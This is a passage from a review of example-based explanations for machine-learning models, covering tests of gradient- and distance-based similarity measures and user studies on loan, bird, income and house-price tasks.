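| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Plain input distance and a distance that uses only a loan officer's weights must both fail the first test, because neither formula includes the model. This is a serious fault if the example is meant to explain the model, but not if it is meant only as evidence about the applicant.

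With a small neural network as the model, input distance passed the identical class test for 93 per cent of handwritten digits but only 26 per cent of photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. Pixels are a reasonable guide to the shape of a digit, but not to what a photograph shows.

The randomization test was lenient. Last-layer Euclidean distance passed with a correlation of 0.62 on one dataset, and the measures that failed had correlations above 0.7 on at least one. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) also found that several methods for scoring training examples gave informative results even on randomly initialised models. So some correlation between the rankings doesn't prove that a measure ignores what the model learned. A low correlation is also weak evidence that a measure is good, since influence functions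 passed this test but did worse than plain input distance on the other two tests.

### Why the gradient measures differ so much

An influence function estimates how much the loss on the query would rise if the model had been trained without a given example. Like the dot product, it grows with the size of the example's gradient. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0), an ordinary training case has (0.9, 0.1), and an outlier has (3, 9). The outlier has the larger dot product with the query, 3 against 0.9. Cosine similarity compares only directions, so it ranks the ordinary case higher, at 0.99 against 0.32. Hanawa and colleagues found that a few training images with very large gradients kept appearing as the top example for queries of all classes. Replacing the dot product with a cosine in another of the measures, the Fisher kernel, raised its average on the identical class test from 0.23 to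 about 0.96.

The cosine of gradients also has an advantage that is easy to miss. For logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of the features into probabilities, Hanawa and colleagues show that

$$\cos(g,g')=\cos(r,r')\times\cos(x,x')$$

where *g* and *g′* are the gradients for two cases, *x* and *x′* are their features, and *r* and *r′* are their residuals. A residual is the list of predicted probabilities after subtracting 1 from the entry for the case's own class. For the query, the predicted class takes the place of the true one.

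With two classes, such as default and repayment, the first factor is 1 if the cases have the same class and −1 if they don't. If all features run from 0 to 1, the second factor can't be negative, so no case from the other class can rank above one from the predicted class. The measure therefore passes the identical class test almost by construction. Any other measure could also pass if the program searched only among training cases of the predicted class.

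In the lending example, the formula ranks applicants within the predicted class only by $\cos(x,x')$, which is plain similarity on the inputs. So for the simplest kind of lending model, the measure that did best in these tests does not use the weights the model gives to income and job history when it chooses among applicants of the same class.

The subclass test is more informative because the class label does not reveal the answer. Hanawa and colleagues checked that the residuals alone do no better than chance on it. On this test, the cosine of gradients scored only slightly higher than the cosine over all hidden layers (0.753 versus 0.738), and both scores varied by nearly 0.2 between datasets and models.

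### Later re-tests

*Instance-Based Neural Dependency Parsing* (2021) applied the subclass test to programs that identify which words in a sentence depend on which others. The hidden subclass was the type of grammatical relation, and systems that searched by cosine similarity usually retrieved examples of the right type.

In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) repeated both plausibility tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 and added two more tests. In one, they mislabeled some training examples and measured how quickly these could be found by following each method's ranking of influential examples. In the other, they made the same alteration to some training images of one class, so that the model would learn to associate it with that class. They then altered test images from other classes in the same way. When the alteration caused the model to assign a test image to the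 first class, a good explanation should have shown one of the altered training images.

| Test | Influence function, digits | Gradient similarity, digits | Influence function, CIFAR-10 | Gradient similarity, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical class | 0.107 | 0.979 | 0.835 | 0.868 |
| Identical subclass | 0.096 | 0.975 | 0.480 | 0.841 |
| Finding wrong labels | 0.991 | 0.030 | 0.907 | 0.276 |
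| Finding the alteration | 0.000 | 0.977 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

Gradient similarity here is closely related to Hanawa and colleagues' best measure, and its CIFAR-10 figures come from a faster approximation. The influence function matched classes no better than chance on digits but did well on CIFAR-10. Yolcu and colleagues suspect this is because they computed influence from the last layer only, which had far fewer parameters in the digit model.

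Influence functions are good at finding mislabelled examples because these have a high loss, while gradient similarity is good at finding examples that the model treats like the query. Researchers test whether influence estimates are right in a different way, by retraining the model on many subsets of its data and checking whether the estimates predict the changes in its output. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) try to make this test more efficient in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*.

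The altered images test faithfulness better than randomization does, because the researchers know what caused the model's errors. But only 72 CIFAR-10 images were available for this test, because the alterations usually didn't cause errors in the CIFAR-10 model.

### Do the neighbours predict what the model predicts?

Kenny and Keane tested feature weights more directly in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*. They took weights from a neural network, used them in a nearest-neighbour classifier, and counted how often the two made the same prediction on test cases. If the weights reflect what the network relies on, the two should usually agree.

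They picked datasets on which an unweighted nearest-neighbour classifier did poorly and a network did better. Before the comparison, they removed the training cases that the network got wrong, so every remaining case's class matched the network's prediction. When they kept those cases instead, agreement fell but the ranking of the methods hardly changed. The table splits their results by the number of classes.

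| Source of the weights | All 7 datasets | 3 datasets with several classes | 4 datasets with two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unweighted) | 0.911 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| Sensitivity (global) | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.952 |
| Perturbation (global) | 0.949 | 0.926 | 0.966 |
| Connection weights (global) | not tested | not tested | 0.954 |
| Linear model around the query (local) | 0.933 | 0.898 | 0.960 |
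| COLE with layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.979 | 0.994 | 0.967 |
| COLE with Integrated Gradients | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.977 |
| COLE with DeepLIFT | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.983 |

COLE, which compares how much each feature contributed to the prediction, clearly did best. Varying the weights from query to query was not enough by itself to improve results, since the linear model fitted around the query did slightly worse overall than the two global methods that were tested on all seven datasets.

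Much of COLE's lead comes from the datasets with more than two classes. For these, it computes contributions to the class the network predicted for each case, so the contributions may partly reveal that class. On two-class datasets, its lead over the unweighted version was 3.6 percentage points. On credit-card default data, agreement rose from 0.971 to 0.990. Kenny and Keane also chose test sets that would be hard for the unweighted version, so the gap may be smaller on other data.

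On images, plain distance in a hidden layer matched the network 84.9 per cent of the time on average, while COLE matched it 99.6 per cent of the time. The gap was largest on CIFAR-10 with features from a large pre-trained network, where plain distance matched 70.5 per cent of the time and COLE 98.4 per cent.

*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* treats agreement between the case-based system's answers and the network's as credible evidence that the case-based system has captured how the network decides. It is some evidence, but two systems can reach the same answer for different reasons. Two sets of weights could also produce the same rate of agreement with the network but lead to the loan officer seeing different applicants.

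### Consistency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, start from the idea that queries with the same explanation should get the same prediction. Let $f(x)$ be the model's prediction for query *x*, and let $C$ be the set of all queries that get the same explanation as *x*. The consistency of the explanation at *x* is

$$m^c(x)=\Pr_{x'\in C}\left(f(x')=f(x)\right)$$

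The consistency for a single query is the probability that a random query with the same explanation also has the same prediction. The consistency of the whole system is the average over all queries.

Suppose a bank explains each decision with the nearest of a few prototypes, and one prototype is nearest to ten applicants. The model predicts default for eight of them and repayment for two. Consistency is 0.8 for each of the eight and 0.2 for each of the two, so the average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. An officer who saw only the prototype and always guessed "default" would match the model's prediction for eight of the ten.

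Dasgupta and colleagues pair consistency with sufficiency, which requires an explanation to hold for the other cases it applies to, even if the system explained those cases differently. Sufficiency therefore needs a rule for when a prototype applies to a case. If a prototype applies only to cases closer to it than to any other prototype, a recipient can't check whether it applies without seeing all the other prototypes. If it applies to every case within a fixed distance, the check is easy, but somebody has to choose the distance.

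The bank could compute consistency for any weights, including the officer's. If many applicants who share a prototype under those weights get different predictions, the prototype is little help in understanding the model. The result also depends on who applies. Weights that work well for employed applicants may work badly after the bank opens a branch in a town full of pensioners, so the bank would have to repeat the test there.

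The consistency measure is less useful when the explanations are nearest neighbours from a large training set. If every query has a different neighbour, no two queries share an explanation, and consistency is perfect but meaningless. Dasgupta and colleagues prove more generally that nobody can verify consistency from samples unless the system reuses its explanations.

Filtering also makes this test uninformative, because if the system shows only cases with the same prediction as the query, all queries that share an example must share a prediction, whatever the weights. Kenny and Keane's agreement score would be perfect for the same reason. These tests can show that an unfiltered similarity measure often picks examples from the other side of the model's decision boundary, but not which of several applicants on the query's side is the best precedent.

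### Outliers that keep appearing

*The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) examines training examples with a high loss, which often look as if they belong to another class. The study used four methods to explain a spam classifier for text messages and a classifier that distinguishes pictures of dogs from pictures of fish. For the pictures, the training examples that appeared in the most explanations usually had a high loss. Such examples may help a developer find faults in the data, but they provide no information specific to any one query.

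One of the four methods, relative influence, penalises examples that affect many predictions. With five examples per explanation, the examples' average similarity to the query rose from 0.52 with ordinary influence functions to 0.76 with relative influence. The average overlap between the explanations of two random queries fell from 0.14 to 0.03.

However, the penalty also removed useful examples. The researchers relabelled some of the text messages to follow artificial rules, such as "all French messages are spam", but left some exceptions. After confirming that the model had learned the rules, they checked whether the explanation of a French message contained other French messages. About 80 per cent of the examples from ordinary influence functions fitted the relevant rule, compared with 30 per cent of those from relative influence. Messages that followed or broke the new rules tended to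 have a high loss, so the penalty excluded them. Similarly, an applicant with a very unusual work history may be the best precedent for somebody with a similar history, despite being a poor one for most people.

### AIDE: influence, proximity, diversity and purpose

Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, try to keep outliers only where they are relevant. Their method first divides the training examples into four groups. For an applicant whom the model expects to default, these would be:

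| Group | Past outcome | Effect on the prediction of default |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Defaulted | For |
| Support by contrast | Repaid | For |
| Oppose | Repaid | Against |
| Oppose by contrast | Defaulted | Against |

Within each group, AIDE keeps only the examples with unusually large influence on the query. From these it picks the small set *E* that maximises

$$\sum_{z\in E}\left(\alpha\,|I(z,q)|+\beta\,P(z,q)\right)+\gamma\,D(E)$$

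where *I* is the influence of example *z* on query *q*, *P* is their similarity (proximity), and *D* is how much the chosen examples differ from each other. An outlier can still get in, but it helps if it resembles the query.

AIDE shows different groups depending on the recipient's purpose. It shows the two supporting groups to explain a correct prediction, "support" and "oppose" for an ambiguous case, and all four groups for a wrong prediction. In one test, the model mistook a fish for a dog. People appeared in the supporting pictures of dogs but not in the contrasting pictures of fish, which suggested that the model associated people with dogs. The researchers then found other pictures of fish with people that the model had also misclassified.

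On the artificial rules for text messages, an average of 89 per cent of AIDE's examples fitted the rule, compared with 80 per cent for ordinary influence functions and 27 per cent for relative influence. AIDE also gave similar explanations to similar queries about as reliably as relative influence, which is less surprising because its formula favours examples similar to the query.

AIDE is the only method in these tests that adapts to the recipient, but it adapts the groups, not the similarity measure. Proximity comes from the model's internal representations, so it is the same for everyone. The researchers set α, β and γ to 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 by trial and error. The purposes also depend on the recipient knowing whether the prediction is right, which a loan officer usually won't know for years. In a survey of 33 volunteers, most rated AIDE's explanations helpful, but they saw no other method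 for comparison.

### Small sets of examples for language models

For language models, Schoenegger and Roth score a whole set of documents by how well a combination of their gradients reproduces the gradient for the model's output:

$$\xi=\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert G\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert G-At\rVert^2}$$

Here *G* is the gradient to reproduce, *A* contains the gradients of the selected documents, and *t* contains their weights, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. The score is in decibels ($10\log_{10}\xi$), so 0 means the selection does no better than a gradient of all zeros, and each additional 10 decibels means a tenfold smaller error.

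They fine-tuned three small language models on a set of instructions and answers and selected documents for 1,000 test cases. The results below are for ten documents and use DataInf, an approximation of influence functions, to estimate influence.

| Selection | Score (dB) |
|---|---|
| Most influential | −22.87 |
| AIDE, adapted to text generation | −20.70 |
| Random | −2.57 |
| Least influential | −0.14 |
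| Most words in common with the test case | 22.24 |
| Words in common, plus coverage | 30.00 |

The coverage method starts with the 100 highest-ranked documents and picks ones that together represent the rest, which avoids near-repeats.

The most influential documents did far worse than random ones, perhaps partly because of how the score treats large gradients. If a selection has only one document, its entry in *t* must be 1. Suppose this document's gradient points in exactly the right direction but is ten times too long. The squared error is then 81 times the squared length of the target, which gives −19.1 decibels. A document with almost no gradient would score about 0, which is why the "least influential" selections look good even though they are roughly as informative as showing nothing.

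The success of word overlap is harder to dismiss because its selections scored far above 0. Word overlap would fail Hanawa and colleagues' first test, since it doesn't use the model. A measure can therefore find examples that the model treats like the query without using the model.

Schoenegger and Roth checked the score by training the model for one more step on each selection and seeing whether its original answer became more likely. The correlation with the score was only 0.09 over all selections but 0.58 among those above 0 decibels, so the score seems informative mainly for good selections. They warn that a high score doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation.

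### One standard of plausibility for everyone

The identical subclass test assumes a single right answer about which cases belong together. Hanawa and colleagues recognise that only some people would accept a frog as an example of why a cat is an animal. They require another cat so that the example will be plausible to any user.

That works for cats because nearly everyone agrees on what a cat is. Past loans have no such agreed subclasses, so one officer might group defaulters by income and another by time in the job. For the applicant in the running example, A would pass the test under the first grouping and B under the second. Whoever chose the grouping would already have decided which feature should count more.

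The other tests do not account for the recipient. The randomization, agreement and consistency tests compare the examples only with the model, and the study of outliers measured relevance by one similarity formula for all readers. Researchers could run the subclass test with each officer's own groupings, which they would have to collect from the officers or simulate. They would also have to report each officer's results separately, because a measure that satisfied one officer for 90 per cent of queries and another for 30 per cent would have the same average as one that satisfied both for 60 per cent.

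## Controlled experiments on whether similar examples help people

An example may improve a loan officer's decisions (accuracy), judgment of when to follow or overrule the model (reliance), or view of the model (opinion). One can improve without the others. In the LEAFAGE study of house ratings, for instance, examples made people more confident without clearly improving their test scores. In all the experiments below, the researchers or their software, not the participants, decided which cases counted as similar.

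### Examples and perceived fairness

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied how people judge automated decisions that go against someone. In one fictional story, an insurer denies its cheapest rate to Sarah, a 35-year-old driver who occasionally breaks the speed limit. In one version, the insurer explains the decision by describing a previous customer, Claire, who was 38, drove about as much as Sarah and had an accident the following year. Other versions explain it by how much each input counted, which changes would have altered the result (a sensitivity explanation), or statistics for people of the same age, sex or occupation.

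In interviews with 19 people, some objected that one person's record is weak evidence about another's. One pointed out that Joel's bad performance didn't mean Jing would also perform badly, because something else might have affected Joel.

The researchers then ran two online experiments. In the first, 325 people each read 12 decisions, all with the same kind of explanation or all with none. With a few exceptions, the kind of explanation made no significant difference to how fair or deserved they thought the decisions were. In the second, 65 people saw four lenders or insurers turn down the same applicant, each with a different kind of explanation. These participants rated the process as less fair, and the factors as less appropriate, when the explanation was an example than when it was a sensitivity explanation. Examples sometimes got worse ratings than the other two kinds as well.

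So the poor result for examples came mostly from direct comparison. An applicant who asks several lenders for a loan might make such comparisons, but an officer who uses one system all day would not. Every decision in the study was unfavourable, and the researchers wrote the explanations themselves without using a real model.

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison with a real model, a logistic regression that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each of 160 people recruited online saw one of the same four kinds of explanation and rated the fairness of six predictions on a seven-point scale. A typical example-based explanation was that the training data contained ten people identical to the defendant, six of whom had reoffended.

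Many people had identical features because the model used only five, each grouped into broad categories. Age and the number of earlier convictions had five categories each, and race, type of charge and juvenile record had two each, which makes 200 possible combinations. The training data included 4,222 people, an average of about 21 per combination.

In 16 per cent of the test cases, most of the people with identical features did not have the predicted outcome. Dodge later used this figure against such explanations. In 24 per cent of the cases, between 45 and 55 per cent of the identical people had the predicted outcome, which is weak support at best. The two groups of cases overlap, so the percentages can't be added. A logistic regression adds up one fixed contribution for each feature value, so it can predict reoffending for a combination of values even if most people with exactly that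 combination did not reoffend. That doesn't prove the prediction wrong, since most of a group of 21 people can easily have the opposite outcome by chance.

In a study by Dodge and colleagues, participants rated predictions explained by examples as slightly less fair than those explained by the influence of each input or by demographic statistics. But the p-values were 0.06 and 0.08, and the difference appeared only after the researchers adjusted for participants' existing views on machine learning and on the use of race. These results only weakly support Dodge's later statement that case-based explanation "was the worst of the bunch".

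A lower rating can also be the correct response. Some of the predictions would have changed if the defendant had been of another race, and participants rightly rated those as less fair. The gap was wider with examples and sensitivity explanations than with the two kinds that describe the model in general, although the evidence for examples was again only suggestive (p = 0.07 against input influence). These predictions lay close to the decision boundary, so the identical people were split almost evenly between those who had reoffended and those who had not. One participant reasonably complained that the software had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom little more than half had reoffended. The participant could make this criticism only because the explanation gave the numbers.

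Neither study provides much evidence about how to weight similarity, because Binns and colleagues invented their similar cases and most of the similar cases in the second study were identical to the defendant.

### Examples that make wrong advice more convincing

Whether examples lead people to accept bad advice matters more than low fairness ratings. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) compared example-based explanations, rule-based explanations and no explanation. Both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow the system's advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved their performance on the task. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. The researchers attribute these results to both kinds of explanation giving details about a single decision but leaving out the reasoning behind it.

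Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, asked 274 people to identify birds in photographs and gave them a reference picture of each species. For each of 12 birds, participants gave an answer, saw an AI system's suggestion and could then change their answer. The suggestion was right for seven of the 12.

One group saw only the suggestion. A second also saw the parts of the photograph that had contributed most to it. A third saw two similar training images, which the software found by comparing latent representations in the network's last convolutional layer. The fourth saw the two images with their important parts highlighted.

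| Explanation | Correct at first | Correct at the end | Switched to correct advice | Kept a correct answer despite wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Features | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

The last two columns cover only the birds for which the participant's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, or the reverse. People who saw examples accepted more of both the right and the wrong advice. The benefit and the harm roughly cancelled out, with accuracy rising by 7.3 percentage points with examples and 7.2 with no explanation.

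The statistical tests mostly pooled the two groups that saw examples, so the evidence about examples on their own is weaker than it may appear from the table. People in the pooled groups kept correct answers less often than people who saw no explanation, by somewhere between 1.0 and 24.6 points.

In a second task, participants had to work out the AI's suggestion for four new birds from the explanation alone. When the suggestion was wrong and both examples showed the suggested species, people scored 34 points higher with examples than with highlighted features. So they could tell what the system had concluded, but in the first task this did not help them reject its mistakes. Casolin and colleagues doubt that the second task measured understanding, since people could work out what the system was predicting without knowing why.

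The similarity measure may have contributed to the problem. If the network misclassifies a crow as a raven, its latent representation of the crow is probably close to those of ravens in the training data, so the search will return two pictures of ravens. These examples are faithful to how the network represents the bird, which is why they make the mistake look better supported than it is.

Knowing the subject may not protect people from being misled by examples. Casolin and colleagues cite an earlier bird study by Morrison and colleagues, in which well-matched examples for wrong suggestions misled experts more easily than others. In Casolin and colleagues' own study, examples appeared to affect reliance only among participants who had started out at least as accurate as the AI, though the evidence for this was weak. These findings are a reason for caution in the loan officer's case, because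 the officer's experience is the main reason for letting their view of relevance guide the search.

### Examples that reveal the model's mistakes

The most favourable result comes from a small experiment in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023). Half of the 26 participants judged whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, using facts such as age, education and working hours. The other half read short online biographies and guessed which of five professions each person had.

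Participants first judged 16 cases alone. They then judged them again with a model's prediction, thinking aloud as they worked. For eight cases, the explanation was LIME's score for each feature. For the other eight, it was the two nearest neighbours by plain Euclidean distance on the inputs, each with the model's prediction and the true answer. The researchers chose cases so that the model was right on ten of the 16.

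Overall accuracy on the income task was 61.1 per cent without AI, 60.6 per cent with feature scores and 71.1 per cent with examples. On the biographies it was 60.0, 64.4 and 71.2 per cent. Copying the neighbours' true answers would have given 63 per cent on income and 60 per cent on the biographies, so the participants must have combined the examples with something else. The improvement with examples was statistically significant for the biographies (p = 0.04) but not for income (p = 0.07).

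The counts in the paper make it possible to compare people's answers to the same cases before and after they saw the prediction.

| Task and explanation | Model wrong: before | Model wrong: after | Model right: before | Model right: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, features | 36% | 18% | 74% | 86% |
| Income, examples | 46% | 38% | 72% | 91% |
| Biographies, features | 44% | 23% | 72% | 89% |
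| Biographies, examples | 51% | 49% | 63% | 85% |

Both kinds of explanation made people more accurate when the model was right. When it was wrong, feature scores halved their accuracy, while examples reduced it only slightly. Each figure for cases where the model was wrong comes from 39 decisions by 13 people, so the exact size of these drops is uncertain.

The main reason seems to be that the examples showed how the model had done on similar cases. Participants saw examples in 78 decisions where the model was wrong. In 23 of these, the model had also been wrong about both neighbours, and participants got 20 right. They got only 14 of the other 55 right. The model had never been wrong about both neighbours when its prediction was correct, so errors on both were a reliable sign of a wrong prediction in the cases participants saw.

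This benefit depends on showing both the prediction and the true outcome for each example, and on including cases that the model got wrong.

### How participants judged similarity for themselves

Participants in Chen and colleagues' study judged for themselves whether the two neighbours were similar, using the features they thought should matter. One accepted an example because the person worked similar hours and had a similar education. Another rejected an example because, at that person's age, the difference between an associate's and a bachelor's degree could be important. Participants also combined features, for instance by inferring someone's career stage from age, education and profession. They used these judgements to decide how much to trust each example.

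This is indirect evidence for recipient-derived weights. If officers discount cases that differ on the features they care about, a search that takes those features into account should return fewer cases they discount. But the experiment didn't include such a search, and the comments don't show that the participants' ideas of relevance were correct.

The comments also suggest that matching examples too closely to what people already consider relevant could remove some of their value. One participant was inclined to classify a person as a psychologist, then noticed that one of the examples mentioned the same organisation as the biography. The example suggested that the organisation had to do with teaching, so the participant changed the answer to teacher. A search using the participant's initial weights would not have favoured an example for sharing the organisation. Other participants also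 learned from the examples which features were relevant.

Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which explanation helped them more. Eleven preferred feature scores, ten preferred examples and five had no preference, but seven of the eleven who preferred feature scores had done better with examples.

Chen and colleagues expect examples to be especially useful to people who know little about the task, because understanding a model's record on similar cases takes little expertise. They report that the five participants who scored lowest when working alone improved from 43.8 to 52.5 per cent. Some improvement was likely even without the examples, since the lowest scores in any group are partly due to bad luck. Most participants also had experience with machine learning, and thinking aloud may have made them examine the examples more carefully than an officer with a queue of applications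 would.

### Comparables XAI: pricing the differences that remain

Even the best available example usually differs from the query, and participants in the income task had to work out for themselves what those differences meant. Zhang and colleagues instead have the system show how much each difference changes the model's prediction, much as an estate agent adjusts the price of a comparable house. They leave the weights in the search unchanged.

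In the illustration, the query is a house with 910 square feet of living area, and one of two comparable houses sold for $600,000. The system adjusts that comparable house towards the query one feature at a time.

| Step | Effect on price | Price after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Actual sale | | $600,000 |
| Living area: 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Condition: 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
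| Distance to downtown: 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

(The second and third prices differ slightly from the sum of the steps because of rounding.) The other house sold for 710,000 dollars, and its adjusted price is 662,300. The system then averages the two adjusted prices, giving more weight to the more similar house:

$$\bar{y}=\frac{\sum_c \rho_c\,y_c}{\sum_c \rho_c}$$

where $y_c$ is the adjusted price of comparable *c* and $\rho_c$ is its similarity to the query. With similarities of 46 and 54 per cent, the estimate is about 620,200 dollars.

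A simpler version would use one fixed rate per feature, such as so many dollars per square foot. That can go badly wrong when the houses are far apart, because an extra 500 square feet may add more to the value of a small house than to that of a large one. The method therefore builds a trace, a series of hypothetical houses between the comparable and the query, and estimates new rates for each stretch. To find a good trace, the program minimises

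$$L=\lambda_F L_F+\lambda_S L_S+\lambda_D L_D+\lambda_M L_M+\lambda_E L_E$$

The five terms penalise a trace for departing from the model's predictions (*F*), changing many features in one step (*S*), changing the same feature repeatedly (*D*), reversing direction (*M*) and taking steps of very uneven size (*E*). The λs set how much each term counts. Making the trace easier to read generally makes it less faithful, so someone has to choose a balance between the two.

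The illustration also shows that a trace can reveal questionable steps that a plain list of similar houses would not. In this trace, moving the house 0.05 miles (about 80 metres) closer to downtown adds 44,800 dollars to its price, which an estate agent would surely question. But the steps lower the first house's price by 29,300 dollars in total, while the model's own predictions for the two houses differ by 49,800 dollars. The trace therefore follows the model only roughly, so an odd step could come from the trace rather than the model.

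### The experiment with 330 people

Zhang and colleagues recruited 330 people online to estimate either house prices or salaries. Everyone saw one to four comparables per case. One group saw no other explanation of the estimate, a second also saw a linear formula fitted to the comparables, a third saw adjustments at fixed rates, and a fourth saw the traces. For each case, participants gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the true value, and the researchers took its midpoint as the person's estimate.

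People with traces made significantly smaller errors than the other groups (p < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges (p = 0.0008). They also did best on a measure that combined the range's width with its accuracy, which matters because a narrower range is only an improvement if it is accurate. The other three groups did about equally well, so neither a formula nor fixed-rate adjustments clearly improved on examples alone.

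Errors fell when people had two comparables instead of one, stayed low with three and rose again with four. The ranges became narrower with the second comparable but not with the third or fourth. Two or three comparables therefore seem enough for this task. The nearest come first, so each additional one tends to be less similar and gives people more to read.

It is less clear that the traces improved anyone's understanding of the model. The interface displayed a combined estimate in every condition, and in tests on house prices without participants, the estimate from the traces was the closest to the real price. People could therefore have done better just by copying it. In an earlier study with 25 students, one described doing nearly that with the fixed-rate adjustments, checking that they went in a sensible direction and then following the resulting price. The main experiment asked people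 to estimate the true value, not what the model would predict, so it can't show whether they did better because the explanation was better or because the displayed estimate was more accurate. It also had no group without examples, so it shows which additions to examples help, but not whether examples themselves help.

In the student study, one participant objected that a salary formula gave education too much weight for somebody who had been working for 25 years. Because the formula showed its weights, the student could see that they disagreed with the system about how relevant education was. A list of similar employees would have hidden this disagreement.

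### What property professionals thought

Zhang and colleagues also interviewed five property professionals with three to seven years of valuation experience. The professionals compared several versions of the explanation, including traces that lacked one of the desired properties. They found some parts of the explanations familiar. One said that no universal rule can set a price because every property differs in many ways, and another said that adjustments can depend on context and personal judgement. They liked changing one feature at a time, as they do in their own work, but didn't mind if the price went up in one step and down in the next.

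They disagreed about the hypothetical houses in the middle of a trace. One often had trouble finding enough comparables and welcomed the extra reference points. Another objected that these houses have no market price, so each further step based on them adds uncertainty. The researchers concluded that the system should clearly label these houses as hypothetical.

The professionals also treated large adjustments as a sign that the comparable was poorly chosen. Pricing the differences therefore doesn't remove the need for a good similarity measure. In the tests without participants, the estimates from the traces became less accurate as the comparables became more distant. The method starts with comparables that someone has already selected, and one professional wished that AI would help select them.

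Lending is also difficult because a past loan was either repaid or not, whereas a house has a sale price that the system can adjust in dollars. Zhang and colleagues suggest applying the method to a model's predicted probabilities in such cases. The bank could show how the predicted risk changes, step by step, from applicant A to the query. But it would then be adjusting the model's prediction for A instead of A's real outcome, and a precedent is useful as evidence because of its real outcome.

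### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they used different comparison conditions. Chen and colleagues compared people's accuracy when they had AI advice and examples to the same people's accuracy when working alone, so the advice may explain part of the improvement. On the matching cases, accuracy with examples rose by about 9 points for income and 12 for biographies. Participants in Casolin and colleagues' study gained 7 points from advice with no explanation.

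In both studies, people improved more with examples than with feature scores, so the results are closer than the studies' conclusions suggest. With feature scores, they gained only 1 and 3 points in the first study and 4 in the second. Both results may mean that feature scores make advice less useful and examples leave its usefulness about the same. This is tentative, because the tasks were very different and the differences in improvement between Casolin and colleagues' groups were not statistically significant.

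The information shown alongside an example probably matters more. Chen and colleagues showed the true answer and the model's prediction for each neighbour. Casolin and colleagues left both out so that examples would not contain more information than highlighted features, which meant that participants could not see that the model had made mistakes on similar birds. Chen and colleagues similarly attribute Wang and Yin's earlier unfavourable result to the use of only examples that the model had classified correctly.

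The two studies also measured similarity differently. Plain distance between inputs does not depend on the model, so the neighbours it finds can contradict a prediction, while neighbours found using the network's own representation tend to agree with it. If this difference contributed to the results, searching the network's representation is more faithful to the model but worse for catching its errors. Neither study tested this directly, but this possibility is a reason to show the officer at least one case that the model did not help to choose.

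Whether exposing a model's weaknesses counts for or against an explanation can depend on the measure. In Dodge and colleagues' study, examples showed that the evidence for some predictions was weak, and people rated those predictions as less fair, which counts against the explanation when the measure is a fairness rating. In Chen and colleagues' study, examples showed that the model had failed on similar cases, and people overruled it, which counts in the explanation's favour on a test of accuracy.

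People can compare two birds at a glance, but they have to compare two applicants feature by feature. Adjustments like those in Comparables XAI are more useful for feature-by-feature comparisons, where people may not know how much a difference matters. However, the type of task doesn't fully explain the results. Casolin and colleagues report that an earlier study with images found that examples helped people spot wrong advice, which is the opposite of their own result. They also report that a clinical study found no significant difference between examples and feature scores in how often people accepted recommendations.

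None of these experiments varied the feature weights while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show whose weights work best. A direct test could divide loan officers into four groups. Three groups would see similar cases from the same table of past applicants, including their outcomes and predictions. The search for similar cases would use the model's weights for one group, each officer's own weights for another and equal weights for the third. The fourth group would see only the prediction. The researchers would need to report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect predictions, because an explanation that only makes people more likely to accept predictions looks helpful whenever the model is usually right.

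## Studies in which people's own sense of similarity guides the search

In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) asked participants which cases they found similar and trained a neural network on the answers. None of the experiments described so far included this question.

They collected triplet judgements by asking which of two pictures looked more like a reference picture. The network then learned from these choices and from ordinary class labels at the same time, by minimising

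$$L=\lambda\,L_{\text{class}}+(1-\lambda)\sum\max\left(d(r,p)-d(r,n)+1,\;0\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual penalty for classification errors, *r* is the reference, *p* is the picture the participant chose, *n* is the other picture, and *d* is the Euclidean distance between latent representations. A triplet adds no penalty once the chosen picture is closer to the reference than the other one by at least 1. If the chosen picture is 2.0 from the reference and the other is 2.5, the penalty is 0.5, and training moves the representations to reduce it.

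With λ = 1 the network is an ordinary classifier, and with λ = 0 it learns only from the judgements. Liu and colleagues mostly used λ = 0.5, which gives a joint measure of similarity based on both the class labels and the judgements. They didn't want a separate network for choosing examples, because its examples would persuade people without justifying the classifier's prediction.

Liu and colleagues tested the measures mainly by showing the recipient the example nearest to the query from each class, without the model's prediction, and asking which class the query belonged to. They call this neutral decision support. In a persuasive version, the recipient saw the nearest example from the predicted class and the furthest example from the other class.

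### Simulated recipients with known weights

The first tests used pictures of two fictional insect species. Head and body size determine the species, while tail length and texture are irrelevant. Each simulated recipient judged similarity by a weighted Euclidean distance over these four features, so the researchers knew exactly which features that recipient found relevant. They measured how informative the weights were by using them in a nearest-neighbour classifier.

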